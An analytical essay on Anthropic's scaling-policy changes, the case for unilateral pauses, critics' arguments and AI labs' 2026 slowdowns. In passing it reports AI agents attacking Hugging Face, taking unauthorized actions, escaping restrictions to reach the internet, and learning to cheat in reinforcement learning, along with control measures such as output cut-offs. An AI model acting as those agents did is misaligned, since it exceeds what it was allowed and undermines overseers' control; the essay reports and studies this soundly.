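A footnote contained an exception. If another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models "would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the danger from all AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate them.

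In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, trace how this exception grew. They say the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second version broadened it to cover any developer that fell short. They conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but that the company gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

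### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever happened. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" them alone. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justified their risks.

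Anthropic still promised to delay its most capable models in two situations. The promise covers only models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table compares what the two policies require when Anthropic has such a model and cannot yet show that it is safe.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
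| All its close rivals are demonstrably careful | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
| Nobody can tell how careful the rivals are | Pause until the safeguards are ready | May continue |
| A rival is reckless enough to endanger the world | May lower its own requirements, but must press for regulation | May continue, but must publish its reasons |

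As Williams and Freund put it, the old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches differ most in the third row, where Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. That may be the usual case, since Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

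The second row also requires all of Anthropic's rivals to be careful before Anthropic has to delay. If three of its four close competitors had excellent safeguards and the fourth had none, Anthropic could carry on. The conditional cooperators in the Zurich public goods experiment gave more as the average contribution rose, whereas Anthropic responds to its least careful competitor. Anthropic's rule makes sense if one reckless lab would cause the disaster anyway, but not if each additional careful lab makes disaster less likely. In one respect Anthropic promises more than most of the students did, because it would at least match its competitors, whereas those students gave somewhat less than the others in their group.

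The promise in the first row may not amount to much time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept both the industry recommendations and the commitments about competitors.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before keeping it required any great sacrifice. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while reckless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. This puts it in a better position than Thomson's mayor, whose guarantee was still in force when the trolley came. If a mayor cancels the guarantee before lunch, people can eat somewhere else. But if the danger is worldwide, the public has nowhere else to go, so advance notice helps it less.

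### How the reasons match the defense

Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge contains most of the level-playing-field defense. Anthropic accepts premise 1, since it is planning for catastrophes that include threats to human existence. It also accepts premise 2, because it thinks outside bodies should probably decide whether each frontier developer's safety case is good enough.

Anthropic then combines premises 3 and 4. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic therefore describes the heavy loss in premise 3 as a loss to the world and does not mention its own revenue. It also goes further than premise 4 by claiming that pausing could do harm, not just that it would do little good.

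This makes the argument a justification rather than an excuse. If pausing would make everyone less safe, Anthropic does not need premise 5, that nobody has to make a large sacrifice to achieve almost nothing. It also does not ask for the leniency we show the taxpayer, who admits that her gift would do some good but denies that she has to make it.

Most of this argument is a forecast of what rivals would do. The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters only where Anthropic writes that from society's perspective "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". On that view, risk that Anthropic creates is no harder to justify than an equal risk it fails to prevent. This is the same assumption as setting k at 1 in the earlier risk calculation. Foot and Quinn would disagree with it, and the policy contains no argument against them.

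The forecast also needs care when a lab uses it to call its own contribution small. Suppose a reckless rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's model has an independent 6% chance. Adding the model raises the total risk by

(1 − 0.20) × 6% = 4.8 percentage points,

which is not much less than 6. The rival's recklessness would make Anthropic's contribution small only if both models were likely to lead to the same disaster. This might be true of misuse, since a terrorist who can get weapons advice from an unguarded model gains little from a second one. It is less likely to be true of agents that escape their own developer's control.

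In version 3, Anthropic calls this kind of comparison with other developers "marginal risk analysis." If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked. One was that the evidence had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. This ambiguity has little to do with the defense, since a company with no competitors would face it too. Anthropic's reason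 resembles DuPont's argument in the early 1980s that the science was not settled. Unlike DuPont, however, Anthropic responded to the doubt by adding safeguards, and it argues that ambiguous results will not persuade anyone else to act.

Another reason was the political climate, which had turned against regulation. This explains why the binding rule in premise 2 had not arrived. Williams and Freund judged that Anthropic's efforts to get strong rules fell short. They think this climate should have led it to push harder, since by its own logic the underlying problem is that no company can act alone. Johnson's argument about the herders leads to the same conclusion.

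Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". But a lab that cannot make a model secure can still decide not to train it, as the old policy required. If the safeguards are out of reach, that shows only that the pause might have lasted a long time. To justify dropping the pledge, Anthropic still has to rely on its forecast that a long pause would do more harm than good.

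Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very costly measures or even a pause. That is a real problem, but it arises because the company that stands to lose from the finding also makes it. Letting outsiders decide would have addressed the problem without abandoning the pause. Governments did something similar for CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, taking over a judgment that DuPont had reserved for itself. Anthropic says no well-established organizations exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund answer that it could do more to help create them.

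They were at first unhappy with the new policy but came to view it more favorably. In their account, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep.

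They are probably right that this is more honest. But being honest about its plans doesn't make it permissible for Anthropic to carry them out. Foot's merchants would not have gained a right to sell poisoned oil by withdrawing a promise to stop. Williams and Freund also accept that losing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would pause.

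### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has long defended building frontier models with an argument he calls the "race to the top". If a careful company shows that safeguards are compatible with commercial success, its rivals will face pressure to adopt them, and governments may later require them. A lab that left the frontier would lose this influence.

There is some evidence for the effect. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so, and say that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. CA23 is critical of Anthropic's strategy but thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy.

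This shows that rivals copied a policy, but not how much safer they became. OpenAI had already had its own framework for more than two years when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The copying also began in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model, so Anthropic didn't need to lead for rivals to copy it. Amodei claims only that the influence is much greater at the frontier. That may be true, but nobody has measured how much greater.

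The same influence could also weaken safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now drop their own commitments to pause without adding anything like its Risk Reports. If Anthropic takes credit for the frameworks others copied from it in 2023, it should also accept some responsibility if they follow it in dropping these commitments in 2026.

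The strength of this argument depends mostly on how rivals actually behave. The distinction between doing and allowing harm mainly affects how much safer a careful leader would have to make its rivals.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he defends this decision while accepting nearly everything the company's critics say about the danger.

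He thinks the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part. In his view, no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

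He also doesn't think the benefits, such as new medicines, currently justify the risk. He suspects that even people who cared only about their own lifetimes would do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more about safety. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He adds that people can easily misuse this justification, for instance if they really just want to take part.

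Yet he does not think Anthropic should shut down on its own. He thinks it does more good than harm because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier company can do well, such as studying dangerous behavior in the newest models and telling the public about it. When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future. He is less sure of this than he would like, and notes that the comparison should account for what Anthropic's employees would be doing instead.

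One can consistently hold that the law should forbid something and that one company need not stop first. The advocate of higher taxes holds similar views. But her rule would make people contribute, while Carlsmith's would protect people from a danger. If everyone has a right not to have a private company impose this risk on them, they have it before parliament passes a law. Carlsmith may mean only that a well-run society would not let companies get into this position. In that case, his first claim is about institutions and doesn't directly imply anything about what Anthropic owes people now.

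Carlsmith's argument for staying is a forecast that compares a world with Anthropic to one without it. A pause is a smaller change than Anthropic's absence, because a lab that canceled its next training run would still have its staff, its existing models and, at least for a while, its income and reputation. So someone can agree with Carlsmith that the world is better off with Anthropic in it and still think the company should stop training more powerful models.

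Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. Michael Dickens, a reader, asked him what conditions would make this right. The pledge then in force was an attempt to write such conditions down in advance, and Anthropic removed it less than four months later. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but neither requires it to drop out of a close race against careless rivals. Carlsmith had written that he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out when it should, despite the commercial pressure to stay.

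### Whether each racer should act as it wants all to act

In a footnote, Carlsmith considers an argument that Anthropic should stop even if its rivals do not. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. Some decision theorists think you should cooperate when the other side reasons as you do, because your choice is then evidence about theirs and you are in effect choosing for both. On this view, a lab should follow the policy it wants all the racers to follow, which is to stop.

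Carlsmith replies that some of the racers do not reason this way. Their stated beliefs and intentions suggest they would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice is not suitably correlated with theirs and cannot influence them. They resemble the free riders in the public goods experiment.

Carlsmith's reply succeeds against the simplest version of the argument, but it doesn't settle the case where three of five labs reason alike and the other two would race regardless. If the three can treat their decisions as linked, each is effectively deciding whether three-fifths of the field stops, rather than one-fifth. Two labs would still be racing, so stopping together might not be worthwhile. To judge that, we would have to know how much time the smaller race would give governments and how much more dangerous the remaining two labs were.

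His reply also does not address a moral version of the argument. One might think that Anthropic should act as it wants everyone to act because making an exception for itself would be unfair, whether or not anyone's choices are correlated. But as with Juvshik's subway comparison, fairness between rivals does not settle whether a lab may endanger bystanders.

Defenders of the labs often claim that some competitors would keep racing whatever anyone else did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an essay by Amodei ruled out doing very much because others would go ahead regardless. If the claim is true of even one well-funded lab, no voluntary pause can end the race. But competitors may not be in a good position to judge each other's motives.

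### Critics inside and outside the company

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from 2024 until the summer of 2026 and came to lead one of its research infrastructure teams. He thinks the company has a reason to judge its rivals too harshly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it desirable to push the frontier forward.

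Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an institutional incentive to keep distrusting the other labs, because a more charitable view of OpenAI, for example, would make Anthropic's own acceleration harder to defend. He thinks employees have a personal incentive too, since those who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He found it unsettling himself.

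This criticism concerns whether we can rely on Anthropic's forecasts, and it does not depend on the difference between doing and allowing harm. The case for staying in the race depends on how dangerous the other labs are, and Anthropic's staff have both money and self-respect at stake in that judgment. Distrust of the other labs may also be partly self-fulfilling, because labs need some trust to agree on a slowdown, and a company that expects its rivals to cheat will find fault with any agreement they propose.

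Zarkesh's evidence is mainly his own experience and hundreds of conversations after he left. He credits Anthropic with sincere efforts on safety and real sacrifices in recent months, but believes it has significantly accelerated the race overall. He doesn't estimate by how much. A lab with a motive to distrust its rivals might still be right about them, but his observation that those rivals had come to share many of Anthropic's concerns counts against the claim that they would all keep racing regardless.

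Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone because they expect to do it more safely than the competition has a greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". He does not claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral.

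This does depend on what the lab is doing. Like Kahn in her argument about the herders, Soares thinks that those who contribute to the danger have a special duty to end the situation that supposedly makes their contribution necessary. He asks for more than she does, since doing "everything" leaves a lab little room for ordinary business.

Soares doubts that Anthropic is meeting this standard. He cites a September 2026 interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If lab leaders play down the danger in public, they make it harder to get the binding rule they say they are waiting for. One interview is weak evidence about a company's whole political effort, but a candid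 answer would have required a much smaller sacrifice from Amodei than a pause.

On November 18, 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

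Critch calls warning about a danger while racing toward it "reformative hypocrisy", and it is not obviously wrong if the warnings are sincere and effective. The charge about self-serving regulation is more damaging to the defense, because a lab that does not really want a fair rule for everyone cannot claim to be waiting for one. Anthropic announced the February 2026 change and explained it at length, so "quietly" does not describe it, although critics had complained about less conspicuous changes before that.

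The signers come closest to the objection about doing harm when they reject a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". This suggests that good results would not entitle Anthropic to do what it is doing, but the short statement gives no argument for that view, and the signers probably do not agree on one. They include Soares, the leaders of groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting to speed it up. Several moral philosophers also signed, including Jeff McMahan, whose test for withdrawing protection bears on whether a lab does harm or allows it.

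### Amodei's reply to Calvin

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's October 2026 reply to another critic, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed nine actions by Anthropic that seemed inconsistent with its warnings, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the removal of the pledge to pause. He also criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

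Amodei replied that the deals and the research spending were ordinary business and came before his call for labs to slow down together. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the bill and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He defended the change to the pause policy as necessary flexibility.

Amodei also gave his own list of things that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. The company had supported California's AI safety law when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese companies. He thought these sacrifices far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

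Mowshowitz agrees that the actions on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices, and they are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere. A company that only pretended to want regulation would have had little reason to make those sacrifices. But they cannot justify continuing to train more powerful models if doing so wrongly endangers people, because making sacrifices for others does not earn anyone permission to put them at risk. The defense of flexibility is also limited. Circumstances do change, and a rigid promise can turn out badly, but people value a pledge to pause largely because it removes a company's freedom to change its mind when pausing becomes expensive.

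Amodei's examples also weaken the claim that a frontier lab cannot afford to act alone. Anthropic kept its biological safeguards without waiting for every rival to match them, and by its own account the cost was reasonable. A lab can evidently exercise some restraint alone without being ruined, so a lab that relies on premise 3 has to say how much more it could exercise.

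## Steps OpenAI and Anthropic took alone in late 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the American government to back an international system that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers acknowledged that no lab could ease off alone without serious disadvantage. That is close to premise 3 of the level-playing-field defense. Yet over the next five months both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work without an agreement to do so, so the premise can be compared with what happened.

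In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz relays how Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Pacing means not attaching a giant rocket engine to a car unless you can turn it off, whereas a pause means stepping on the brakes.

### OpenAI's pauses

In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By August it was making such decisions itself. It slowed work on its upcoming model Astra, as its own safety policy required, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and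 it may learn to cheat.

Anthropic took a similar step, pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its own agents took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But it disclosed this only at the start of September, two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause, so OpenAI was not responding to any public move by Anthropic. Each company seems to have been reacting mainly to its own accidents.

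On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions again and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI had decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, but that ChatGPT and its service for software developers kept running.

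The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models became that dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

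Anthropic took only one of the essay's three steps alone. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei left common standards and limits on the speed of progress to an agreement among companies in democratic countries. That agreement would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He left an understanding with China to governments.

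The evaluators had started work by November 30, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. The law would let the government block a model that put the public at unacceptable risk, and would bar companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

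Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of these rules without waiting for Congress. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He promised a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. It held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models' abilities to safety and security work and was moving more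 than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Unlike the rest of Amodei's position, this promise does not depend on what rivals do. He apparently accepts that if safe AI were impossible, Anthropic should not build AI even though somebody else would. Foot could agree, but Amodei may have a different reason. A careful lab would then have no advantage over a careless one, and so nothing to gain by continuing.

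The promise may also have little practical effect. Anthropic has not said what evidence would change its mind, and it would judge that evidence itself, as DuPont did under its 1975 pledge. Even if everyone at Anthropic shared Carlsmith's view that nobody has an adequate plan, Amodei's condition for stopping would not be met, because they could still believe that safe AI is possible.

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, premise 4 is a poor excuse for the danger from a lab's own models, as it was in the Hugging Face case.

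A commenter called RogerDearnaley defends Amodei's refusal to stop alone, in the discussion below StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another racer does. Stopping would then be a bad bet. These are illustrative guesses, and the conclusion also depends on how racing affects everyone else. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of finishing first if it races and no chance if it stops. Racing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if the extra competition makes the others hurry, so that their chance of success falls to 50%, the overall chance becomes

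1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%,

and Anthropic has gained nothing by staying in. Like Carlsmith's forecast, this compares racing with stopping for good, and it doesn't tell us whether Anthropic could afford a delay of six months.

### What the steps cost

| Step | Length | Stated reason | Known cost | Did a rival do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks of that training | Anthropic paused riskier training for several weeks |
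| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its top models | 11 days from September 20 | An agent reached the internet | The training run it abandoned | None known |
| Anthropic lets in embedded evaluators | Ongoing | To let outsiders check its commitments | None published | Others promised outside audits, but not this kind of access |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment | Possibly part of its lead | None known |
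| Anthropic holds back general releases | Until its filters improve | To prevent misuse | Some launches slipped | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic moves staff to safety | No end date given | To strengthen alignment, security and safeguards | The work of over 100 people on models' abilities | OpenAI shifted resources to safety in August |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | A first step toward a legal speed limit | Slower research, by an unknown amount | None known |

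Neither company seems to have published how much these steps cost, but investors showed no sign of abandoning either. During its September pause, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said, however, that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a six-week delay would ruin the company.

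Labs can evidently manage short pauses like these, so premise 3 is false if it means that a lab cannot hold back at all. Both companies kept most of their income because they kept selling their existing models. The premise could still be true of a longer pause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks without progress would use up about half its lead, and a year would leave it nine months behind. A lab might lose few customers while it still had the best model, but many once it fell behind. We therefore cannot estimate the losses from a year-long pause by multiplying the losses from a six-week one.

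The loss might still be smaller than Anthropic implied when it argued for dropping its pledge. Amodei now concedes in a footnote that a lab without the lead still has some influence over its rivals' safety.

Anthropic may have given up even less than those six weeks. Another commenter below StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an insider would expose a fake delay. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, but evaluators with the same access as employees could check what Anthropic's computers were doing. This is one reason Amodei calls such access the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

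### How much the steps slowed the race

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so its progress did not stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the 14-day waiting period stayed in place throughout the coming period of rapid progress, he expects it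 would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put these off by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are even roughly right, premise 4 holds for the pretraining delay, which did little to slow the race. But the shorter measure achieved more, so a lab cannot conclude from one weak step that all unilateral restraint is futile. It first has to look for the kind of restraint that achieves the most relative to what the lab gives up. The companies paused in August and September for a different reason, to give themselves time to contain and monitor their own agents.

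Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing. He too would accept racing as a last resort, but he wants to pause first and see how China responds, whereas Amodei wants to keep building while governments negotiate.

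Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the standard that Anthropic sets for others. He argues that a company racing to the front so that others will copy its safeguards also encourages them to race. He considers this a bad trade because the safeguards at Anthropic's "top" are still "woefully inadequate". He supports much of what Amodei asks of Congress, and agrees with him that America's lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

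His objection is persuasive if the safeguards are too weak for superintelligence, and Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But it is a stronger objection to Anthropic's pursuit of the lead than to the steps it took in the autumn. Holding back a training run and moving researchers to safety work do not encourage anyone to race, even if they fall far short of what is needed.

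### Whether rivals followed

A lab that holds back may still achieve something if its rivals respond, but so far there is little sign that they have. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself, according to Constantin. The reinforcement learning pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, but neither company had made its pause depend on the other's. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Rivals can hardly match a pause if they don't know when it will end or what would end it.

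OpenAI offered something more predictable on November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

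Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next (in practice, words or pieces of words), then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gave the right word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five it would have a perplexity of 5. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so the limit would be a perplexity that no lab could go below without stronger safeguards. A lab that pledged to stop if the others stopped would then be committing to a number that other labs could check.

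Four days later, Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan replied in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning if used as a measure. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its text prediction, and both companies had linked this kind of training to their agents' misconduct that summer. A badly chosen limit could therefore increase the danger labs were trying to avoid.

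A lab gives up far less by publishing a few figures than by holding back, so Kaplan's quick reply is weak evidence that Anthropic would match a long pause. But it suggests that the two companies can discuss common terms in public, which makes it harder for either to claim that it can't find out what its rival would accept.

The companies came closest to a joint commitment on September 29, when President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

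The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and its four layers of controls do not oblige anyone to delay a training run, keep a model from the public or stop if the auditor finds a problem. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

The accord is therefore not the binding rule in premise 2, though it narrows the defense. A signatory can no longer say that it would be the only one to accept outside audits and would be at a disadvantage as a result. It might still suspect that others will cheat, and unlike the agreements Johnson had in mind, this one has no penalties.

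### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be deciding how fast AI develops. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require practices it has already adopted. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public offering.

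The charge that a rule would benefit Anthropic is weaker than it looks, because a company that adopts a good practice early will usually gain when the law requires it of everyone. DuPont, for example, stood to profit from limits on CFCs that the world needed. Karpf was also responding to the September essay. In November Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models, including Anthropic's, and for a federal law that let states go further in most areas. These proposals go beyond self-regulation, though Anthropic has not yet had to comply with such a law.

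Karpf's criticism of the embedded evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators who earn much less to end up applying for jobs there, and says those who earn a similar amount would depend on people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed.

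These are predictions about evaluators who had not yet started work when he wrote, and even imperfect evaluators may notice things that outsiders cannot. But Anthropic let them in voluntarily and could send them away unless a contract prevents it. They are most likely to find something Anthropic would rather keep quiet when a long delay is becoming expensive, which is also when the public would most need them to stay.
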